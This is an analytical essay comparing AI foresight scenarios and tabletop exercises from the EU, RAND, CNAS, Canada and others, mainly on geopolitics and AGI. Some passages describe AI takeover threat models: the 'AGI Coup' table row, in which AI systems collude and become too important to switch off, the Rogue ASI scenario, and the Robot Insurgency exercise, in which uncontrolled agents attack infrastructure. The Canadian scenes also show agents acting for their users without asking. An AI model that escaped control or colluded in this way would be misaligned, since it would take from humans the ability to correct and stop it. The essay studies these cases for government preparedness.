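Other EU bodies have written scenarios about particular uses of AI. The European Economic and Social Committee represents employers, workers and civil society. Its 2024 paper, *The future of AI in the world of work*, presents scenarios for jobs in 2035 based on two uncertainties, geopolitical tension and public acceptance of AI. In the most favourable scenario, countries cooperate and adopt common standards because they face shared problems such as climate change. In a study commissioned by STOA, the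 European Parliament's science and technology panel, researchers, publishers, funders and journalists imagined how generative AI could change scientific publishing and collaboration by the mid-2030s.

The EU's broader foresight reports don't focus on AI. *Reference Foresight Scenarios*, from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes the EU's place in the world in 2040. ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2040*, produced by a network of EU institutions, covers long-term trends in general. The Commission's 2025 foresight report discusses frontier AI as part of a wider argument about resilience, according to CADE's *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*. These reports can help an official fill in the background of an AI scenario, such as an ageing population, but they can't replace a set of scenarios that differ in how AI develops.

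### Dependence or speed

The British and OECD scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. CFG's scenarios also vary the speed, but much of what happens to Europe in them depends on who supplies the technology. The Commission distinguishes most of its scenarios by Europe's position in the world.

A European hospital that wants to buy an American AI system for diagnosis could use the OECD scenarios to ask how good such systems might be in 2030 and whether they could work without a doctor's supervision. It could use Big AI to ask what would happen to patients if the supplier suspended its service during a trade dispute. The better the system performs, the more harm a suspension would do, because the hospital will have come to rely on it and may have let its own skills decline. A hospital that used only one of these sets of scenarios could easily miss this connection.

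*Europe 2031*, a newer European project published in June 2026, returns to a single story. Co-written by Daan Juijn, who also co-wrote the CFG set, it follows a fictional Commission official who can't persuade her bosses to take AI seriously. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the scenario calls for Europe to build bargaining power and accept "ugly trade-offs" rather than bet on huge projects that might fail. The story may well persuade more politicians than a table of nine parameters would, but it argues for only one course of action. To find out whether that course would still make sense if AI progress stalled, an official would need to test it against a scenario like Plateau.

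## RAND's eight geopolitical outcomes of AGI

The European scenarios are about countries that depend on foreign AI. At RAND, Pavel and colleagues wrote eight scenarios about the United States, which led the world in AI development when they published in 2025. They assumed that AGI would be developed and examined who would gain or lose power from it. Pavel and Ke had raised the same question in *AI and Geopolitics* (2023).

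### Assumption-based planning

The method behind the scenarios comes from RAND's work for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) explain that national security planners had typically extrapolated current trends to find the most likely future. That was reasonable in a stable world, but after the Soviet collapse no single future was very likely. Their alternative starts with an existing plan and looks for the assumptions that could make it fail. The right-hand column below applies its five steps to an invented American plan to stay ahead of China by restricting exports of advanced chips.

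| Step | What the planners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Important assumptions | List the beliefs about the future that would force a major change of plan if they proved false. | Allies that make chips and chipmaking equipment will enforce the restrictions too. |
| 2. Vulnerabilities | Look for plausible events that could break each assumption within the planning period. | An ally decides that the lost sales cost too much. |
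| 3. Signposts | Choose events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening. | The ally approves more exports to China. |
| 4. Shaping actions | Act to make the assumption hold, or to make it fail if that would be better. | Offer the ally better access to American AI. |
| 5. Hedging actions | Imagine a world where the assumption has failed, and prepare for it now. | Strengthen cyber defences against a China with plenty of chips. |

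Planners need to finish the first two steps in order but can do the other three in any order. Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. Dewar illustrates the difference in a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, with someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

The book also describes a case from 1987 that resembles today's debate about AGI. A proposed American military doctrine relied on a reasonable but unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. When RAND's analysts pointed this out, the planners changed the doctrine to address the assumption explicitly.

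### How Pavel and colleagues used it

Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted some possible futures and then interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. In confidential interviews of about an hour, the experts discussed an earlier set of outcomes, and their comments helped the team expand it into the final eight.

The earlier set included a "New Renaissance", in which people keep AGI under control and use it to make great scientific progress. In another outcome, governments halt AGI because it is too dangerous. In the other three, governance fails and power passes to the AI itself, to one country or alliance, or to groups outside any government's control. The final set has no direct successor to the New Renaissance. Its two favourable scenarios are favourable to the United States, and other countries may see them differently.

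Pavel and colleagues used only part of the Army's assumption-based planning method, which tests an existing plan. They had no particular plan to test, so they wrote the fictional worlds first and then explained what each would require. They say they used the method to find signposts, but the report does not list them or give matching shaping or hedging actions. A department therefore has to start with its own plan, find the scenarios that would make it fail and work out the remaining steps.

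### The eight scenarios

RAND wrote eight scenarios, one for each combination of answers to two questions. The first is whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development.

| Scenario | Developers | Result | What happens | Main assumptions |
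|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | The US gains | American, European, Japanese and Chinese developers all build AGI. The US and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips. | Allies cooperate, AGI makes money, and defences keep up with attacks. |
| 2. Cold War 2 | Several | Adversaries gain | The US and China build roughly equal AGI, and the US loses its clear economic and military edge. | AGI stays expensive, but neither country can stop the other from building it. |
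| 3. The Wild Frontier | Several | Both lose | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals. Governments can't cope with so many threats at once. | AGI is cheap and easy to build, copy or steal. |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | Several | Halt | A serious AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI. The US and China both cheat. | The accident happens early enough, and AGI stays hard to build. |
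| 5. The New '90s | One | The US gains | Washington takes direct control of AI development, and other countries fall more than a year behind. | AI favours attackers, and the US can lead without much foreign help. |
| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | One | Adversaries gain | China puts AGI to use throughout its society and exports surveillance systems. Unemployment and unrest weaken the US. | AGI suits authoritarian governments, partly because it tells leaders the truth when officials won't. |
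| 7. The AGI Coup | One | Both lose | AI systems pursue their own goals, work together and become too important to switch off. | Safeguards fail, and AI systems can collude well enough to overthrow governments. |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Halt | China fears permanent decline as the US pulls ahead, and may threaten or use force, perhaps over Taiwan. | Losing access to chips and other key supplies can stop a country's AI programme. |

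Some of the stories don't fit their labels. In the Corked Bottle, both powers secretly keep developing AGI, only more slowly. The AGI Coup is classified under development by one actor, but it begins with several companies and states racing. Mushroom Cloud Computing ends before it is clear whether a war starts or AI development actually stops.

The scenarios also omit centralised development under international control. Some of the experts favoured this in the form of a "CERN for AI", a single international body that would develop AGI in the way that CERN brings countries together for nuclear research. Officials therefore can't use the scenarios to compare such a body with American leadership.

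### Cold War 2 from assumptions to outcome

In the Cold War 2 scenario, building AGI still takes huge data centres, advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so only large companies and states can afford it. The US and China take the lead, and each tries without success to deny the other research and resources.

The US and China end up at rough parity, which RAND counts as a gain for China because the US had been ahead. Neither government feels able to slow down. Both build autonomous drones, submarines and cyber weapons, and compete to make other countries dependent on their AGI. Disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea create many situations in which the two sides' weapons could encounter each other.

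The two countries trust each other so little that they barely coordinate on safety, and their rules diverge. An accident or a misread manoeuvre could therefore start a war that neither side wants, though none has started when the scenario ends. Pavel and colleagues suggest more openness about AGI development and "Track Two" diplomacy, in which experts from outside government talk when officials can't.

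Changing a single assumption could turn Cold War 2 into one of several other scenarios. If AGI becomes cheap, many more groups can build it, as in the Wild Frontier. If American chip restrictions work, the US pulls ahead, as in the New '90s, but that success could also frighten China into the confrontation in Mushroom Cloud Computing. An official who wants to tighten the restrictions should therefore test the policy against all four scenarios, because the restrictions could be too weak to put the US ahead or effective enough to provoke China.

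### Why the eight are not a forecast

Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios with the largest effects, not the most likely ones. They argue that governments may need to prepare for an unlikely event if the damage would be catastrophic. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who was writing about Pearl Harbor when he warned against the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

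The argument is sound, but it depends on how unlikely the larger loss is. In an invented example, a 2 percent chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $20 billion, more than the $15 billion from a 50 percent chance of losing $30 billion. If the chance of the larger loss is only 0.01 percent, its expected cost falls to $100 million. The scenarios can help a government notice a danger, but not decide how much to spend on addressing it.

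The number of scenarios of each kind does not show how likely that kind is. The US gains in two of the eight because the grid has two boxes for that result, which does not mean it has a 25 percent chance of coming out ahead. The eight scenarios also leave out more ordinary futures, such as one in which AGI makes both countries richer without changing the balance between them much, or one in which it spreads so slowly that governments have decades to adapt.

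RAND asked its interviewees which of the earlier outcomes they considered most likely and which they preferred. The report summarises the interview themes but doesn't give the answers to these two questions. Even a rough tally would have helped readers see how far the final scenarios are from what the experts expected.

### Does centralisation decide who gains?

The grid pairs each of the four geopolitical outcomes with both centralised and decentralised development. The US gains in one scenario with several developers and in one with a single leader, and so do its adversaries. The scenarios therefore can't demonstrate, as Pavel and colleagues say they do, that the degree of centralisation is "a crucial determinant" of the outcome. If centralisation decided the outcome, some of these combinations should have been impossible or at least very hard to write a scenario for.

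The outcomes depend more on other assumptions than on the number of developers. The first two scenarios both have several developers, but allied cooperation and control over chips help the US in one, while efforts to deny resources to China fail in the other. The New '90s and the AGI Coup both have a single leader and differ mainly in whether people can control the AI.

The interviews offer some independent support. Many experts thought that a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, and that having many systems would give access to a larger number of untrustworthy people. However, the experts could hardly avoid discussing centralisation, because the interview script included questions about what would happen if private companies led development, and then if the US government took over the computing resources.

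The distinction between one developer and several is also too coarse. Cold War 2 and the Wild Frontier both count as decentralised, though the first has two main powers and the second may have thousands of groups with AGI. Two governments can negotiate with each other, but no treaty could include every criminal group with a copy of the software.

Centralisation probably matters most in its effect on the kind of danger a government has to prepare for. If AGI is widely available, police forces and infrastructure operators need to defend against many attackers. If one developer controls it, much depends on that developer's security and intentions. Governments can also influence centralisation through export controls, research funding and rules about who may develop AI. That makes it a good axis for a policy exercise, even if it doesn't determine who wins.

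### Which scenarios depend on a lasting lead

The New '90s depends most heavily on the assumption that the first country to develop AGI will stay ahead. In this scenario, American AGI speeds up research, which strengthens the US economy and military, while other countries take years longer to put AGI to use. If China caught up within months, the scenario would turn into something like Cold War 2.

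The first scenario also needs a lasting American advantage, which comes from faster adoption of AGI and allies' help in limiting the supply of chips, rather than from being first, since Chinese developers build AGI too. Authoritarian Advantage similarly depends on China leading in the use of AGI across society, which it could do even if an American company made the original breakthrough.

Mushroom Cloud Computing could happen even if a lead would not last, because Chinese leaders who believe that falling behind would be permanent may take enormous risks to prevent it. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, China stays close behind, so there is no lasting lead.

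Pavel and colleagues are cautious about the underlying assumption because a "fast follower", a country that quickly copies the leader, might get most of the benefits unless it lacked the computing power to do so. They raise this caveat when discussing the first scenario, but it matters at least as much for the New '90s.

### The dispute over first-mover advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, made an influential case for a decisive lead in superintelligence. He argues that the US could fall behind on hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft and still preserve the military balance, but that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. If he is right, coming second could be disastrous however well a country prepares.

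RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives a framework for telling a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one. In one view, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, as they have with other technologies, while in the other, the leader can use AGI to make its lead permanent.

Whether a head start lasts depends on whether AGI speeds up the leader more than copying speeds up the follower. As an illustration, suppose one country is 12 months ahead and its rival, by copying, makes 1.5 months' worth of progress every month. The gap shrinks by half a month each month and disappears after two years. If instead AGI doubles the leader's speed and the rival continues at the ordinary pace, the gap grows to 36 months' worth of work in the same two years.

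RAND has since published an argument against planning for a winner. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because each side expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. It involves making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the US can get through the transition to AGI however it unfolds.

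"Rideout" aims to make the US more resilient, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of AI development. It would be useful in Cold War 2, where both countries have AGI and neither can eliminate the other's. It would also help in the Wild Frontier, where governments face many attackers. In the New '90s, the spending might look wasted, but the US would know that only afterwards. The policy is weakest in Mushroom Cloud Computing. A more resilient US might deter a Chinese attack, but China would still have reason to fear permanent decline if American AI kept advancing at full speed.

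Others have tried to deal with that fear. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which countries would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from RAND's AGI newsletter, rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI, and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Sabotage would be a risky basis for stability because the target might not be able to tell a limited attack from the start of a war.

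In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. RAND as an institution has therefore not settled on whether racing helps or harms stability.

For a government that doesn't know whether a lead would last, Rideout is the better starting point. It is useful whether or not rivals catch up, while a strategy built on winning can fail because the lead disappears or the AI escapes control. Resilience may also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses scenarios with different costs from AI risks to argue that small advantages in resilience could grow into decisive ones over time. But resilience would not be enough if superintelligence made every defence useless,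 the possibility Aschenbrenner raises, so officials should keep looking for evidence that a lead is reinforcing itself.

The assumption already affects the advice governments get. In RAND's crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were willing to bypass normal government procedures.

### How other security institutes approach the question

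*Superpowers and AGI*, from CNAS, describes four phases of competition between the US and China, rather than eight outcomes as RAND does. At first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then one has it, and finally both do. This makes it easier to study how one situation leads to the next. For example, a lead that looks permanent in the third phase may prove temporary in the fourth. CNAS cautions that the phases could blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives.

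Like Pavel and colleagues, CNAS takes AGI as given and writes mainly for American policymakers, but it is more sceptical about what AGI would bring. A country would have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength or influence, which could sometimes be too expensive or unworkable. CNAS also finds that AGI is less central to AI development in China than in Silicon Valley. Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing both assume that Chinese leaders consider advanced AI vital to national power, so American planners should monitor whether that assumption holds.

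Two of the CNAS recommendations expose gaps in RAND's scenarios. One is to hedge by preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. The other is to hold an exercise on when and how the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. In RAND's set, only China considers using force to stop a rival's progress. A version of the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario with the roles reversed would be uncomfortable for American officials to discuss, but probably more useful to them, because it would concern a decision they might have to make.

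The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI Memo* (2025) compares the American and Chinese paths to AGI by current technology, national ambition and infrastructure, but does not include a set of scenarios. Measuring these three factors regularly would be a reasonable way to judge whether the world was moving towards Cold War 2 or the New '90s.

Canada's *AI National Security Scenarios* is closer to RAND's set in form. It comes from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, with about 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible worlds. They selected five for 2030:

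- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves, but businesses, criminals and armies use it much more.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many tasks and may be one breakthrough away from AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or states control superintelligent AI, and their rivalry could lead to war.
- **Hyperpower:** One company or state controls the only superintelligence and uses it to hold back competitors.
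- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control the superintelligence.

The Canadian organisers, like Pavel and colleagues, favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. But they included the possibility that AI progress stalls, and they made human control a separate variable. They also distinguished between one leader, two leaders and many, so they don't group a rivalry between two states with AGI for everyone. Each scenario comes with suggested policies, which makes the Canadian set easier to use in a short meeting than RAND's, but it covers the geopolitics in less depth.

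The two sets differ most over what happens when one country leads. American dominance is a good result for the United States in the New '90s, but in Hyperpower the main danger is global tyranny, even if the leading country is a democracy, because whoever controls the superintelligence could use it against fellow citizens as well as foreign rivals. The Canadian report suggests that people in established democracies might be safer if several military powers controlled the strongest AI together, since each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. RAND avoids the problem by assuming that American policymakers find ways to keep AGI safe and properly governed. An American department that uses the New '90s to argue for central control should test that assumption before considering the threat from China.

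## Scenarios staged as a crisis for officials to answer

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior members of the US government during an AI crisis and must recommend a response to the president. Readers of RAND's eight written scenarios, which describe how AGI might change the balance of power, don't have to make any decisions. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that the effects of AGI are too large and uncertain for governments to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. They expect American policy to develop through crises, so they use the exercises to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

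### How an exercise works

Each exercise lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 people, who do no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of top officials that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned department but don't have to imitate whoever runs it.

RAND writes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost towards a world transformed by AI. For example, a company's claim to have built AGI requires a response within days, but it is also a sign that much larger changes may follow. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are otherwise much as they are today.

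In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information. The players then discuss their aims and the courses of action that their fictional staff have proposed. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and the players advise the president again and reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record which judgements the advice depended on, which capabilities the players lacked and which "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, they wanted.

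By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the organisers. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

### Two Moonshots

Six groups played Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

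Players first had to decide whether to believe these technical claims. China's timetable might be unrealistic, and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Predd and colleagues concluded that the government needs its own way to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and an agreed way to work with the companies before one of them asks for help.

Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American development. They also considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Sharing data is harder to reverse than a subsidy, because a government can't easily take back secret data after a company has trained a model on it.

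The players disagreed most about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or accelerate American progress, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Better intelligence would only partly settle this disagreement, since the disagreement also depends on which danger a person considers worse. The related dispute over first-mover advantage is easier to study in advance, and players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead in AGI would last.

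### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown.

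RAND ran this exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with very different groups. The analysts in the table came from RAND and other research organisations.

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

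Only the fourth group consisted of people with government experience. Smith and colleagues often note how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials reacted differently from the analysts.

In every group, the preferred response depended on who the players thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin cooperation it needed a week later.

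The players also leaned towards aggressive, even disruptive, measures because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Isolating data centres doesn't deserve that label, because cutting off an unaffected one could needlessly disrupt hospitals and banks. The players asked for better estimates of the social and economic damage that emergency measures would cause.

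All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. It would need to know which systems were in use and get quick cooperation from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. It would also need off switches that still worked after an attacker had taken over the software, so some players suggested building physical ones into the machines. Two groups discussed the risks such switches could pose to security and civil rights.

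In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would need to coordinate any response. Players in two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

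The exercise produced three main priorities for preparation: rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, infrastructure with working backups, and a detailed response plan. Rapid analysis may require partnerships with AI companies, because most of the experts work there. All four groups also thought international cooperation would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to China in place before a crisis.

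### The same method with European officials

RAND Europe, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, later ran a version with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model developed with government backing, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks.

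The officials had no agreed threshold for when such attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards, so pressing one company was no longer enough.

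One of their ideas is more practical than most of the American ones because it doesn't require a new law or agency. A government that funds an AI developer or buys its products could make its next contract conditional on the developer sharing more information about the risks.

### The Ottawa workshop

For the Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers sent participants a background paper and asked them to discuss its five scenarios. Participants didn't play roles or have to agree on a response. Two of the scenarios were split for the discussion, Hypercompetition into company and state versions and Hyperpower into American and Chinese versions, which made seven in total.

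Even in the AI Stall scenario, participants expected wider use of existing AI to transform national security. Criminals would gain skills that once took training, and many services could come to depend on the same few systems. In the scenario with rival state superintelligences, participants feared that one side might misjudge the other's strength and attack first. They considered export controls necessary but warned that badly designed ones could increase tension.

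The participants' assumptions are clearest in the two versions of Hyperpower. With the United States in control of the only superintelligence, they saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. They also raised the possibility of an American military coup. Yet some called Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group found no benefits in it. Several trusted the United States because it was Canada's ally. When the discussion turned to what would happen if American politics changed that relationship, some could only suggest hoping to stay on good terms, which would not be an adequate plan for Canada whichever country was in control.

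Participants discussed responding to a rogue superintelligence by destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, a much larger version of an idea from Robot Insurgency. They accepted that this would cause mass starvation and social collapse, so they prioritized preventing such a system through international agreement. They also wanted stockpiles and isolated computer networks in case prevention failed.

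The workshop's main finding is that governments must prepare for possible AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is not a forecast. The organisers argue that even a 5 percent chance would be too large to ignore, given the stakes. They had put superintelligence into three of the five scenarios before the participants met, so the discussion could explore what would follow if it arrived by 2030 but provided little independent evidence that this was plausible.

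The organisers divide their proposals into "no regrets" policies, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They suggest that governments may need to start on both kinds as soon as possible. That is reasonable for emergency plans, but some of the bets conflict, so a government could prepare for them all but not fully carry them all out at once. For AI Stall, for example, the organisers recommend removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they propose international limits on overall adoption if automation goes too far.

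The international monitoring of AI capabilities that participants called for would help with that choice, especially if governments agreed in advance what to do when AI reached a certain level. It would also give officials the kind of threshold that the European exercises showed was missing.

### How much to conclude from an exercise

Exercises are good at exposing missing powers and information, partly because someone can check the results afterwards. If no participant knows who can order a company to switch off its robots, a government lawyer can find out whether anyone has that power.

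The check is necessary because the right expert may not have taken part. Players in Robot Insurgency didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used a list of sectors from the Department of Homeland Security. Smith and colleagues name five parts of the government from which they invited participants. These include the State Department and the Treasury but not Homeland Security, which may already have had some of the knowledge the players wanted.

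The exercises are much weaker evidence of how a real government would behave. A two-hour discussion can't reproduce the pressure of a crisis or a president's own preferences, and two-thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between groups may come from the script as well as the players. In the second turn, the players learned who the attacker was, which they had most wanted to know. A real government might have to make decisions for months without that information.

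An exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, because the script starts with one. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, and no attack like the one in the script happened then. A department that had treated the script as a forecast would have been wrong, though that doesn't count against the exercise.

The script also influences which gaps the players notice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In other exercises, players facing an unexplained cyberattack wanted to identify the attacker, and those facing a company's claim about AGI wanted to verify it. Each request is sensible, but a treasury that can fund only one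 can't use the exercises to choose among them.

The organisers answer such objections by saying that their goal is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues add that a wide variety of participants helps to identify what matters when nobody knows how a problem will develop. This is a good reason to use the exercises to find gaps, but it doesn't support Girven's larger claim that the exercises form a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than their understanding. To produce that evidence, RAND would need to give similar groups the same crisis with one fact changed and compare their decisions.

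Smith and colleagues plan future runs of Robot Insurgency in which some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may have better-protected infrastructure. If the players still can't agree on a response, faster identification is less useful than the first four groups assumed. Smith and colleagues also intend to give players draft response plans to criticise.

A finished plan needs a different kind of test, one that involves the people who would carry it out. The EU ran such a test for conventional cyberattacks in June 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026), more than 5,000 people from governments, EU bodies and industry spent two days responding to simulated attacks on railways and shipping, using the EU's updated crisis procedures for the first time.

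## How the foresight units of smaller governments approach AI

Foresight units in Canada, Estonia and Finland have concentrated on how landlords, schools, insurers and benefit offices use frontier AI. Most governments can influence that use, but they have no leading AI companies at home and can do little to speed up or delay frontier AI itself. In RAND's American exercises, by contrast, the players advise a president whose country is home to those companies.

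### Canada's twenty insights

*Policy Horizons work* lists AI as one of Policy Horizons Canada's four current subjects. The federal unit takes guidance from a committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants in their departments. For the AI project, it reviewed the literature and interviewed experts and officials. In February 2025 it published ten "insights", short essays that each cover the situation today, possible futures and their implications. It later published ten more, and the 2026 scenarios combine all twenty.

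Several insights concern limits that better models may not remove. Bias could be permanent because people disagree about what is fair, and an algorithm often can't satisfy two definitions of fairness at once. Predictions about individuals could stay poor because a model learns from past cases and can't allow for new circumstances in someone's life. The unit cites the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning system to look for childcare benefit fraud. The system wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts. Over 3,000 children were taken from their homes, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

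The unit also concluded that rules aimed only at large models may not work, which matters to any government that has no power over the big developers. Phi-3, a model from early 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which came out in late 2022 with 175 billion. A model 46 times smaller needs far less powerful hardware, and the authorities may never know that someone is running it.

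Policy Horizons Canada gives its clearest description of the AI abilities it expects in its thirteenth insight, *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025). Two friends' AI agents could compare calendars, reserve a restaurant table and order a car. More advanced agents might run a whole business while the owner collects the profits. They could also make serious mistakes, such as ordering bandages when someone needs an ambulance. In the accompanying story, an office worker called Anju finds that her AI assistant has already answered five of her seven new emails. She is delighted but feels strangely guilty, and plans to talk to the assistant about it.

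The evidence in the insights was already out of date when they were published. The 2025 report treats GPT-4 Turbo as the most powerful general-purpose model and repeats a forecast that the world could have 75 billion connected devices "by 2025".

### Four scenarios that could all happen at once

Policy Horizons Canada presents each 2026 scenario as a list of changes in society, illustrated with comics, stories and invented documents.

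| Scenario | Daily life | One of the scenes |
|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere all at once | AI operates in nearly every public and private space, and many people have accepted the end of privacy. | In a Toronto station, smart glasses identify strangers and advertise a sale to someone who needs jeans. |
| Wired for connection | People let AI agents manage their friendships and love lives. Some prefer AI partners. | A man leaves a bar, and his agent sends a rejection to the woman he was talking to, criticising her for not using an agent. |
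| Algorithms in the shadows | Institutions have rushed to use unreliable AI, and people can't find out who is responsible for the harm. | A phone hears its owner complain about a friend and blocks the friend without asking. |
| Automation's ripples and riptides | AI changes most jobs without fully automating them. Firms adopt it, give up and try again. | A company asks a worker it laid off to come back, but she has used AI to start her own business. |

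The British and RAND scenarios mostly exclude one another, since progress can't both stall and accelerate. The Canadian ones differ mainly in the part of life they cover, so all four could be true of the same country in the same year. Two of them use the name Mariana de la Fiction, one for a mother whose son's school has more than 20 cameras and sensors in its classrooms and desks, and the other for the privacy officer of an insurance company that collected too much data. The repeated name may only be a running joke, but the two characters could be the same person.

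A department can therefore use the scenarios as a checklist of problems, but they are less useful for testing whether a plan depends on one kind of future. They help most with such a test when the plan depends on public trust in AI. People in Wired for connection rely on their agents for advice and companionship, while a disaster in Algorithms in the shadows could turn the public against AI, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. Officials could ask what would happen to people who depend on an AI companion if such a disaster forced its maker to withdraw it.

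### The automated landlord and the insurance letter

In one comic, a woman with good credit and a good job applies for 22 apartments, is instantly rejected each time, and never learns why. Her current landlord uses a system called Landlord AI. When a camera records her brother arriving at midnight to look after her son while she works, the system deducts 10 points for an unknown man. It deducts another 25 for an "unauthorized occupant" after it detects a ball and a doll on the patio. Landlord AI can share this information with other landlords, whose screens list her as having frequent night visitors and undeclared residents.

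The screen also has an "Override" button, so a law that only required a human to be able to change the decision would already be satisfied. That law wouldn't help her, because a landlord with plenty of applicants has no reason to press the button. A right to see and correct the record would be more useful.

A scene in *Automation's ripples and riptides* shows the drawbacks of a stricter review rule. After complaints about an AI system's mistakes, a man sits up until midnight checking hundreds of decisions by hand. He finds the work important but dull, and his employer expects him to be as fast as the machine. Policy Horizons Canada points out that if people must review every output, an AI system is only as fast as its reviewers. A housing ministry could use both scenes to decide which rejections deserve a proper review and who should pay for it.

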